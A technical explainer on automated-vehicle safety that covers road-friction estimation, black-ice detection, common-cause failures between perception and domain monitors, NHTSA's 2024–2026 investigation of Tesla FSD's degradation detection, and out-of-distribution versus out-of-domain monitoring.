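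Even this limited test has drawbacks. At 108 km/h, a one-second test measures friction only over the 30 m the car covers, so it can miss ice on a bridge just beyond. Braking the rear axle on a slippery road can lock its wheels and destabilise the car. This happened repeatedly in an early implementation on wet basalt, even when driving straight ahead. Working the two axles against each other also wastes energy. At 50 km/h, raising the force steadily to 7,000 N over two seconds turns about 97 kJ into heat. Repeating that every 200 m would use roughly 6 litres of petrol per 100 km if the engine were 25% efficient. An electric car can recover part of the energy by braking with a motor, but the test still wears its tyres.

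It therefore makes more sense to use manoeuvres that are already part of the trip. An automated shuttle brakes at every stop, so it can test friction by braking a little harder than necessary at the first stop on a cold morning, at low speed and with nobody behind it. Such opportunities are rare on a long straight highway.

### Steering torque

In a bend, the tyre's sideways force acts slightly behind the centre of the contact patch and tries to straighten the wheel. The distance between the two is the pneumatic trail. As the back of the patch starts to slide, the force moves forward and the trail shrinks. *Estimation and Decomposition of Rack Force for Driving on Uneven Roads* (2020) gives the brush-model formula for it, which can be written as

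$$t_p = \frac{a}{3}\,\frac{(1-z)^3}{1 - z + z^2/3},$$

where $a$ is half the length of the contact patch and $z$ now depends on the tyre's sideways slip.

The trail times the force is a torque proportional to $(1-z)^3$, which shrinks much sooner than the force does. When the tyre uses half its grip, the sideways force is 19% below the value it would have with unlimited friction, while the torque is 50% below. At 10% of the grip, the figures are 3% and 10%. A car with electric power steering can estimate this torque from the steering motor and column.

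The advantage is smaller in a real car because steering geometry adds a fixed mechanical trail. If that is as long as the initial pneumatic trail, the 50% fall becomes 35%. Friction in the steering and bumps in the road also add errors. Svendenius and Wittenmark describe a neural network that estimates friction from the sideways force and the torque without needing the slip, and its precision improved as the tyre used more of its grip. The method also needs a bend or a steering movement, so it is of little use on a straight road.

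*Road Friction Estimation* (2007), a Swedish project, took three approaches as far as early prototypes in test vehicles, including one that estimated friction from tyre forces and torques.

### Recognising the surface

The methods described so far measure the effect of friction on the car. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) explains that cause-based methods instead measure properties of the road or tyre that correlate with friction. For example, a camera can detect snow on the road. These methods work at zero slip, and some can examine the road before the tyres reach it.

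The basic weakness of surface classifiers is that each type of surface corresponds to a range of friction. Wet asphalt may have a friction coefficient of 0.8 if it is coarse and new and the tyres are good, or less than 0.5 if it is polished, the tyres are worn and the water is deep. Even a classifier that always named the surface correctly could not narrow that range. Camera classifiers may also lose accuracy in unfamiliar places, as the weather classifiers did.

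Near-infrared sensors are better suited to telling water from ice. Water and ice both absorb light strongly at wavelengths around 1.5 micrometres, but ice's absorption peaks at a slightly longer wavelength. A sensor shines light of two or more wavelengths on the road and compares how much of each comes back, which cancels some of the difference in brightness between light and dark asphalt.

Optical sensors have more difficulty detecting water and ice far ahead than close to the vehicle. Light aimed from a height of 1.5 m at a spot 30 m away meets the road at an angle of about 3°. At that angle, a smooth film of water or ice reflects roughly 70% of the light away from the sensor, and little of the rest returns. A sensor aimed steeply at the road near the bumper gets a much better signal, but at 30 metres per second the vehicle reaches a spot 2 m ahead in less than a tenth of a second. Wet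 ice, which is among the most slippery road surfaces, is also harder to detect because the water absorbs light before it reaches the ice.

Thermal infrared sensors measure the temperature of the road surface, which is more useful than air temperature. A surface at 6°C is very unlikely to carry ice, but one at −3°C may be icy, dry, or wet with salty water that has not frozen, so a low temperature makes ice more likely but does not confirm it.

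Some methods estimate friction from its correlation with sensor data, including data from acoustic and temperature sensors (Khaleghian, 2017). A microphone near a wheel can pick up the hiss of spray on a wet road, which indicates liquid water but not necessarily low grip. The sound also depends on speed, tyre tread and pavement, and a passing truck can drown it out.

### Black ice

Black ice is a thin, clear layer of ice through which the dark asphalt shows, and it can look just like a wet road to a camera. Water has a refractive index of about 1.33 and ice about 1.31, so from directly above, water reflects 2.0% of visible light at its surface and smooth ice 1.8%. A polarising filter can reveal a shiny film but can hardly distinguish water from ice, because the angle at which their reflections are most strongly polarised differs by only about half a degree.

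The next table compares the kinds of evidence. The slip values come from the brush model with the stiffness used above and a $\mu$ of 1, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Evidence | Dry asphalt | Wet asphalt | Black ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Grey, matt | Dark, shiny | Dark, shiny |
| Near-infrared reflection | Little absorption by water or ice | Absorption typical of water | Absorption typical of ice |
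| Surface temperature | Any | Usually above 0°C, lower with salt | 0°C or below |
| Tyre sound | No spray | Spray | Little or no spray |
| Slip at a steady 90 km/h | 0.25% | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Braking at 3 m/s² | About 1.7% slip | About 1.9% slip | Wheels slide before reaching it |

A road may be icy if it looks wet but produces no spray and its surface is below freezing, though none of these observations alone proves it. The near-infrared sensor and the brakes distinguish water from ice most directly, at or very near the car.

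The rarity of black ice makes a camera's verdict hard to use. Suppose that on winter nights 5% of the stretches that look wet are icy. A hypothetical classifier flags 80% of the icy stretches and 10% of the merely wet ones. When it raises a flag, the probability of ice is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.30,$$

so seven flags in ten are false. When it raises none, about 1.2% of the stretches are icy all the same. A car that passes 100 such stretches in a night would meet ice without a warning about once. Average accuracy over dry, wet and snowy roads says almost nothing about this case. A useful test would report black ice separately from wet asphalt, at a stated distance and in darkness.

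### Planning with a range of friction

A vehicle that cannot pin down $\mu$ can still drive so that it would be able to stop at the lower end of the range. The stopping calculation is the one used for fog, except that friction now limits the deceleration to $\mu g$. On a level road the distance is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². For a delay $\tau$ of 0.5 seconds and ideal braking this gives:

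| $\mu$ | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Stopping distance from 108 km/h | Highest speed that allows stopping within 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 m | 72 m | 129 km/h |
| 0.5 | 27 m | 107 m | 104 km/h |
| 0.3 | 40 m | 168 m | 82 km/h |
| 0.1 | 105 m | 474 m | 49 km/h |

Friction is in the denominator of the stopping-distance formula, so the same estimation error matters far more on a slippery road. From 50 km/h, a car needs less than 2 m more than predicted if friction is estimated at 0.8 but is really 0.7, and about 49 m more if it is estimated at 0.2 but is really 0.1. Planning with the average is dangerous for the same reason. If $\mu$ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.1, the average of 0.45 gives a stopping distance of 29 m, but the car would need either 19 m or 105 m.

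A cautious planner assumes a low friction coefficient $\mu$ that the true value is unlikely to fall below, and sets speed and following distance accordingly. It also uses this value to limit speed in bends, since the highest speed in a bend of radius $r$ is $\sqrt{\mu g r}$. For a radius of 150 m, that is 98 km/h at a $\mu$ of 0.5 and 44 km/h at 0.1.

Black ice makes even this rule unstable, because the plausible values fall into two separate groups. Suppose the planner uses the value that $\mu$ exceeds with 95% probability, and the road is either wet, with $\mu = 0.5$, or icy, with $\mu = 0.1$. At a 4% chance of ice, the rule gives 0.5 and allows 104 km/h with 100 m of clear road. At 6%, it gives 0.1 and allows 49 km/h. A small change in the evidence should not halve the speed, so the planner should weigh the probability of ice against the harm of a crash at each speed. When even a low speed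 leaves too much risk, the planner has to decide whether to leave the domain.

A car that slows down for possible ice brakes and steers more gently, so it uses less of the available grip and collects less information about friction. Unless it gets this information another way, such as from a short test on a straight stretch before the bend, it may keep to 49 km/h long after the road has dried.

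## When one cause disables both driving perception and the domain monitor

A crash outside the ODD with no warning usually takes two failures. Task perception, the sensing and recognition used for driving itself, misses something important, and the domain monitor misses the exit. For a vehicle outside its ODD, let $F$ be the event that perception fails dangerously and $M$ the event that the monitor misses the exit. The probability of both is

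$$P(F \cap M \mid x \notin D) = P(F \mid x \notin D)\; P(M \mid F,\, x \notin D).$$

Suppose perception fails dangerously in 10% of exits from the operational design domain, and the monitor misses 5% of all exits. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of exits, or one in 200. If the monitor instead misses 60% of the exits in which perception has failed, both happen in 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 of exits, which is twelve times as often.

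The monitor's overall miss rate would hardly reveal the difference. If perception fails in one of every ten exits, a monitor that misses 60% of those exits but catches all the others misses 6% of exits in total, compared with 5% for the independent monitor. A useful test therefore has to count misses among the exits in which perception failed. Catching 59 out of 59 such exits shows with 95% confidence that the monitor's miss rate in them is below 5%, but collecting 59 takes about 590 exits.

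A cause that affects both perception and the monitor can also make the problem easier to detect. Very dense fog blocks the camera's view and turns the whole image grey, so a monitor may detect it more easily than thin fog. The dangerous causes are those that hide a vehicle or a pedestrian while the rest of the image looks normal.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers call the failure of two supposedly separate protections from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear safety work in the 1970s, is the simplest way to calculate its effect. Two identical components each fail with probability $q$, and a share $\beta$ of those failures comes from causes that disable both. The probability that both fail is then approximately

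$$\beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^2.$$

With $q$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 10%, this gives about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give.

Perception and the monitor are different components, so a modified version fits them better. Let $\beta$ be the share of perception failures whose cause also disables the monitor, and $m$ the monitor's miss rate in the remaining perception failures. Then

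$$P(M \mid F,\, x \notin D) = \beta + (1-\beta)m.$$

The table keeps the 10% perception failure rate and compares two monitors.

| $\beta$ | Both fail, with $m$ = 5% | Both fail, with $m$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% of exits | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 1.45% | 1.05% |
| 0.6 | 6.20% | 6.02% |

If perception and the monitor share no causes of failure, a monitor that is ten times better makes double failures ten times rarer. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same improvement makes them only 28% rarer, and at 0.6 it has almost no effect.

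Nobody has a dependable value of $\beta$ for automated driving. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, provides a checklist for estimating the factor, which gives 1% to 10% for sensors. Those figures are meant for hardware faults in industrial equipment. Fog differs from such faults because it is one of the conditions the monitor exists to detect, and it affects every camera on the car at once. A $\beta$ well above 10% is plausible for two functions that rely on cameras.

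### What perception and the monitor can share

| Shared element | Example of a cause | Why both may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lens or housing | Condensation behind the cover | Both receive the same blurred image |
| Sensing principle | Fog in front of several separate cameras | Every camera loses contrast over the same distance |
| Early layers of a neural network | Unfamiliar glare | The layers discard faint detail before either function can use it |
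| Training data | Few scenes with airborne dust | Neither function has learned what dust hides |
| Power supply | A drop in voltage | Both stop or restart together |
| Designers' assumptions | "Fog thickens gradually" | Both react too slowly to a sudden fog bank |

A power failure is usually the easiest of these to handle, because a simple timer can detect that images have stopped arriving. Condensation is harder. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, a report by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, describes moisture that forms between the lens and the outer cover of Tesla's cameras and that the software sometimes fails to detect. A washer that sprays the outside would not remove this moisture.

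Many designs use one network whose early layers extract edges and textures, with separate later layers for detecting vehicles and judging image quality. This saves computing power and gives the monitor direct access to the information that perception uses. But if glare erases a vehicle's outline in the early layers, neither set of later layers can recover it.

Training data can cause the detector and the monitor to fail together even when they are separate networks. Suppose human annotators label only the vehicles they can make out in a foggy image. A detector that misses a car hidden by the fog then gets no penalty in training, and a monitor trained on the detector's recorded errors never receives that image as an example of failure.

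Programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students, working separately, had written to the same specification. Across a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for any team to handle, and dense fog is presumably one of them for camera software.

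### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The most detailed public case of this problem concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver assistance system that the driver must supervise constantly, not an ADS. Tesla calls it a "partial automation system", the SAE term for Level 2, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). But FSD includes software that is supposed to detect when conditions have degraded the cameras and warn the driver, which is much the same job as a domain monitor's.

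Tesla developed this degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. A fatal crash occurred on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to such conditions, in an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. By the time the agency closed this phase, on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed the suspected problem to the monitor's failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

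The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The number of crashes had risen to nine, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first phase, reported that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. These conditions included glare and airborne obscurants such as fog and dust.

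Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system did not detect the degraded state or alerted the driver too late. According to NHTSA, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it in each of these crashes, so perception and the warning both failed, as in the formula.

NHTSA is investigating these concerns and has not found that the vehicles have a defect. Its letters use the term "alleged defect". The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains, but it can also close the case without seeking a recall.

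The nine crashes cannot give a value for $P(M \mid F,\, x \notin D)$. Suppose glare blinds the cameras in 1,000 episodes, the system warns in time in 950, and every driver who gets a timely warning avoids a crash. All the crashes then come from the other 50, so every crash report describes a missing or late warning, even though the monitor missed only 5% of the episodes. Nine may also be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and in its 2026 summary opening the engineering analysis, the agency raised the possibility of under-reporting for parts of the period.

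### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). They cover much of the missing data, including monthly mileage in each driving mode and details of every crash in reduced visibility in which FSD was active at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began. The request excludes conditions that the car can clear, such as ordinary rain that the wipers remove.

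Several requests require Tesla to state how long the system takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it comes into view, to issue an alert after detecting it, and to hand over control after the alert. A car moving at 30 metres per second that needs two seconds to recognise a dust cloud and one more to alert the driver travels 90 metres before the alert. The agency also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and at what distances it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

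For two versions of the detection software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", NHTSA has asked for the size of the training, validation and test data, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. These counts would give the monitor's overall miss rate. To calculate its miss rate when driving perception also fails, investigators would need to know in which of those cases FSD had failed to detect a vehicle or misjudged the road. NHTSA also asks about changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused, and whether these changes affected the detection of real cases.

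A correct warning from the monitor is of little use if the driver does not notice it. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected safety. The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. NHTSA says the reported circumstances suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening.

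The driver is a further protection in a Level 2 car, but she and the cameras both rely on visible light, so low sun that washes out the image may also dazzle her. She still has an advantage over a Level 3 user who is watching a film, because someone watching the road usually knows when she is dazzled.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has given most of its technical answers in confidence. In a letter of 18 December 2024, it argued that publication would let competitors improve their own technology, and asked for permanent confidentiality. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later answer that has no public version. The public record therefore covers the agency's concerns in detail but includes very little of Tesla's defence, which is a reason for caution in judging either.

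Two parts of that defence are public. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that its "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Tesla also analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the updated detection system might have affected only three of them if it had been installed. NHTSA's concerns extend to the updated system, and the agency is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

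Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the list of crashes and the history of changes to the system. As of early December 2026, the case appears to be still open, with no recall. Electrek reports that the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027 in this case.

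### The argument for cameras alone

One of the delayed answers concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. In *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Electrek infers that the document almost certainly analyzes situations that radar detects and cameras miss. The title suggests this, but the contents are not public.

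Musk argues for removing radar because a poor second sensor can make a good first one worse. In messages to Electrek's editor, he wrote that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar. Conventional car radars measure height poorly, so a metal bridge over the road can resemble a stopped vehicle, and software that relies on the radar then brakes unnecessarily. Cameras also read signs, lane markings and brake lights, which are all designed for human eyes.

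Whether a second sensor hurts depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose that a camera and a radar measure the same distance with independent, unbiased errors whose standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$. Weighting each by its reliability gives a combined error of

$$s = \left(\frac{1}{s_1^2} + \frac{1}{s_2^2}\right)^{-1/2},$$

which is always smaller than either. With a camera error of 1 m and a radar error of 3 m, it is 0.95 m. A simple average gives 1.58 m, which is worse than the camera alone. Musk's claim can therefore be true of a particular system, but it describes badly chosen weights more than a property of radar.

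If fog raises the camera's error to 10 m, the best combination of camera and radar has an error of 2.9 m. Software that keeps the weights it used in clear air, 0.9 for the camera and 0.1 for the radar, has an error of 9 m. Adding a radar to the driving software's inputs is therefore not enough, because to change the weights the software must detect that the camera has become unreliable, which is the monitor's task.

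Musk told Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution imaging radars have been widely available for years, and reports that Tesla's engineers had warned Musk against relying on cameras that rain or sun could blind. The outlet is openly critical of Tesla, but Musk's concession supports its case for adding radar.

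The noise argument against radar is even weaker for monitoring. A carmaker can leave the radar out of the driving decisions and use it only to check the cameras. If the radar tracks a moving object 50 m ahead for two seconds while the camera software reports an empty lane, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before it knows which. Radar echoes will cause some false alarms, but the designer can reduce them by requiring the disagreement to last.

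### How far cameras, lidar and radar fail together

A different sensor helps only against causes that do not affect it too. The entries below are typical effects on sensors in working order.

| Cause | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Severe in cameras facing it | Usually slight | None |
| Darkness | Severe outside the headlamps' range | None | None |
| Dense fog or dust | Severe | Severe | Slight |
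| Heavy rain | Moderate | Moderate | Slight to moderate, worse with water on the cover |
| Wet snow stuck to the front of the car | Blocked | Blocked | Sometimes blocked |

Lidar thus complements a camera well in glare but poorly in fog. Radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so in fog with a meteorological range of 100 m it loses only a few per cent of its echo from an object 60 m away. A lidar would lose nearly all of its echo in the same conditions. Raindrops are closer in size to the radar's wavelength, so rain of 50 mm per hour weakens the radar echo by roughly 40% at that distance.

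Road measurements show the same trend. In the MUSES recordings, fog removed most of the distant lidar points. The K-Radar project compared detectors of similar structure and found radar more robust than lidar in bad weather. Radar also performs less well in some conditions, such as heavy rain.

Such results give each sensor's average, and averages do not determine how often sensors fail together. If a camera misses 40% of vehicles in fog and a lidar misses 30%, the share that both miss could be anything from 0 to 30%. Independence would make it 12%. But both sensors tend to miss the distant vehicles. Suppose that half the vehicles are near, where the camera misses 10% and the lidar 5%, and half are far away, where they miss 70% and 55%. The averages are still 40% and 30%. Even if the two sensors fail independently at each distance, both miss

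$$0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.70 \times 0.55 \approx 0.195,$$

or nearly 20% of vehicles. If a radar misses a tenth of vehicles at any distance, independently of the others, all three miss about 2%.

To measure the joint rate directly, researchers would have to record all the sensors at once, determine which vehicles were present, and count those that every sensor missed. Satellite positioning on the other test vehicles could establish which were present in fog, when human annotators cannot.

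Because radar works almost normally in fog, its data contains hardly any sign of fog. A monitor can infer fog from radar only when the radar detects vehicles, guardrails or signposts that the cameras have lost, so on a road with few objects in range it may have nothing to compare. Outside weather data, such as readings from a roadside visibility sensor, does not depend on the car's lens and is useful even on an empty road.

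### A separate monitor and different training data

A carmaker can also reduce what the domain monitor shares with the driving system without adding a sensor. A small program can calculate contrast at known distances from the raw image, without using the driving network's layers or training data. It still shares the lens and the sensing principle. The program is simple, so it is easier to test, but it can fail when something ordinary happens, such as a truck covering the part of the road it measures.

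How such a monitor treats missing evidence matters as much as whether it is separate from driving perception. A program that searches for fog lets the car continue when it finds none. A stricter program would let the car keep its speed only if it had recently detected a fixed object, such as a sign on the stored map, at or beyond the stopping distance, which could be 71 m at 95 km/h. If fog, dirt or a failed camera prevented this detection, the car would have to slow down. Many failures that would otherwise go unnoticed would instead cause a needless slowdown, and the car would slow on empty roads with no suitable object at that distance. The rule would also not protect a pedestrian in dark clothes, who is harder to detect than a sign.

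More varied training data helps with conditions that were rare in the original set. Adding dusty and glaring scenes to the monitor's data is worthwhile even if perception trains on the same scenes, because it can lower both failure rates. It reduces $\beta$ less, because two networks trained on plenty of fog still cannot recover information that fog removes from the image. Labels from another sensor could help more. If a test car's radar and a satellite receiver in the vehicle ahead show that a vehicle was present, developers can mark every frame in which the camera software missed it and train the monitor on those failures.

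An added monitor helps only to the extent that it catches cases the existing one misses. If driving perception and the first monitor both fail in 6% of exits from the operational design domain, a second monitor that misses 20% of those cases leaves 1.2% of exits undetected. One that misses only 6% of all exits, but 90% of those cases, leaves 5.4%. Either choice also adds false alarms. If either the first or second monitor can stop the car and each raises a false alarm in 1% of trips, up to 2% of trips end in a needless stop. A designer therefore gains most from a second monitor that uses different evidence and has a low false-alarm rate.

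## Unfamiliar inputs and out-of-domain situations

Many proposed monitors compare current sensor data with a neural network's training data and raise an alarm when the two differ too much, instead of estimating fog or friction. Sensor data unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution input. It differs from an out-of-domain situation, which is a state of the world outside the ODD, whatever the sensor data look like.

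Researchers often treat leaving the ODD and receiving out-of-distribution inputs as the same problem. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) uses "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably. A review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), treats detecting an ODD exit as a task for out-of-distribution detection. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the two because a camera supplies a distribution of pixels, while people describe an ODD in terms of weather, roads and traffic. Torens, Jünger and colleagues, who flew both kinds of monitor on a drone, report in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025) that the aviation regulator EASA also defines the two separately and expects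 developers to write monitoring requirements for both.

### Four combinations

| | Conditions inside the ODD | Conditions outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Ordinary traffic on a clear day | Heavy rain that is common in the training data but not approved; ice that looks like a wet road |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A van with a forest printed on its sides, on a clear day | A sandstorm |

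A detector of unfamiliar inputs correctly identifies whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD) in ordinary traffic and in the sandstorm. The printed van triggers an alarm even though the car is inside its ODD. That alarm may still be useful, since the driving software could fail to recognise the van.

Heavy rain causes the opposite error. A developer may have collected thousands of rainy images, while the regulator has approved the system only for light rain. The detector then doesn't flag a downpour as unusual, but a rain sensor with a numerical limit would detect that the rain is too heavy. The icy road is harder to detect, because if ice and water produce the same sensor data, no detector using that data can tell them apart.

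Many inputs that are familiar from training can lie outside the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, researchers checked a public set of 12,212 training images for runway detection against a written ODD and found only 64% of them inside it. A detector fitted to the whole set would have learned to treat the other 36% as normal, so the researchers removed those images before training.

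### What the score measures

A detector computes a score $s(y)$ from the measurements $y$ and flags the input as unfamiliar when $s(y) \ge \lambda$, a threshold chosen by the developer (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). One common method uses a classifier, which assigns a probability to each class it was built to recognise, such as car, truck or cyclist. The score is high when the highest of these probabilities is low. Another method uses the network's features, the numbers that one of its last layers computes from an image. The detector stores where the training images of each class lie in this feature space, and the score is the distance from the new image to the nearest class.

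Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither the top class probability nor the distance from the training images measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A low top probability shows doubt about which known class applies, while a short distance shows only that the image resembles the training images in the features that separate those classes. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The distance-based detector ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

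They also tested 14 classifiers trained on a much larger set of photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the methods based on class probabilities missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Larger networks did better, but results improved slowly with network size on the hardest images, where even the largest network produced indistinguishable features for some familiar and unfamiliar images.

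One remedy is to train the network to report low confidence on a collection of unusual images, but in one test by Li and colleagues this reduced accuracy on altered but recognisable images by over 10%. A car network trained this way might report low confidence in light mist that it could otherwise have handled. Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else", which works if the unusual inputs in training resemble those on the road. Li and colleagues cite autonomous driving as a case where unusual inputs differ each time.

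A detector's performance can also change when its network does. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that a network's accuracy did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked on it. A developer who updates the driving network therefore has to test the detector again, even if the update made perception more accurate. These studies mostly used photographs of objects, so their percentages do not carry over to cars. In cars too, however, a detector's score does not directly measure whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain.

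Even a perfect measure of familiarity would be only partial evidence about the ODD. Suppose a vehicle spends 2% of its time outside its ODD, and the detector flags 40% of those moments (sandstorms, but not rain or ice) and 3% of the moments inside. After an alarm, the probability of being outside is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.40}{0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.03} \approx 0.21.$$

When the detector raises no alarm, the probability that the vehicle is outside its operational design domain is still about 1.2%, not much lower than the 2% assumed without a detector.

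### Inputs on which the model is wrong

A network can also fail on a familiar input inside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but has too few training images. A third sign might be well represented in the data, but the network fails to learn it because of how the developers configured the training.

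In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. They argue that a safety monitor should detect inputs outside this scope, because wrong outputs cause the harm. A monitor that detects only unfamiliar inputs can miss familiar ones that the model gets wrong, which can be dangerous. It can also reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well, but this only makes the system less available.

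They also consider "out of distribution" too vague to test against. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Nothing in the images determines at which step they leave the training distribution, but the network's errors can be counted at every step using the correct labels.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector to find out how much a better one could achieve. It rejected every image from outside the familiar test set and accepted every image from within it. They tested it on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately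 manipulated. The ranking of six real detectors also changed when they were scored on detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs.

Other papers have proposed related definitions. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) keeps the term "out-of-distribution" but defines it by the model's performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as within scope if the network's internal representation contains the features its prediction normally relies on. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) recommends assessing unfamiliar-input detection and error detection together.

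Detecting errors is closer to what safety requires than detecting novelty, but it is not sufficient for a vehicle. On an icy road, the camera software may identify every car and lane correctly, so that every input is within its scope, and the car still cannot stop in time. The ODD has to cover the tyres and brakes as well as the camera's network.

### Three monitors on the same task

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compared all three kinds of monitor on the task of locating a runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation against the permitted approach. The out-of-distribution monitor flagged images with extreme brightness, saturation, amount of edges or entropy (how varied the pixels are) compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values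 with those from correct detections in training.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data. In the table, the middle three columns are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
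| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together rejected almost half of the errors, and the paper concludes that they complement each other. However, they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed about 41% of the errors. The error rate fell only from 20.2% in the whole test set to 17.7% among the images they accepted. The model-scope monitor was the most selective, as 38% of the results it rejected were wrong. For each of the other two, the share was roughly a fifth, about the same as in the whole test set.

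A second test added artificial fog and other image defects. The written ODD requires clear weather, but the ODD monitor had no weather data, so it could not detect the fog. The out-of-distribution monitor flagged 95% of the images in the densest fog and 40% in the lightest, compared with 19% of the original images. The out-of-distribution monitor could serve as a rough alarm for dense fog, but it would miss most cases of light fog.

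In the densest fog, the network was still right on about 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. The paper counts these rejections as lost availability. However, every foggy image was outside the written ODD, so by that standard the alarms were correct. A developer has to decide whether to judge alarms by the network's accuracy or by the ODD before calling any of them false.

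### Limits written down and limits drawn from data

That choice depends partly on how the ODD is defined. The road-vehicle standards set limits on physical conditions. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead defines the ODD as the conditions under which using the learned component does not endanger the system. The paper trains a monitor to predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave the ODD. With this definition, being inside the ODD means being safe, but a regulator cannot read the limits in advance.

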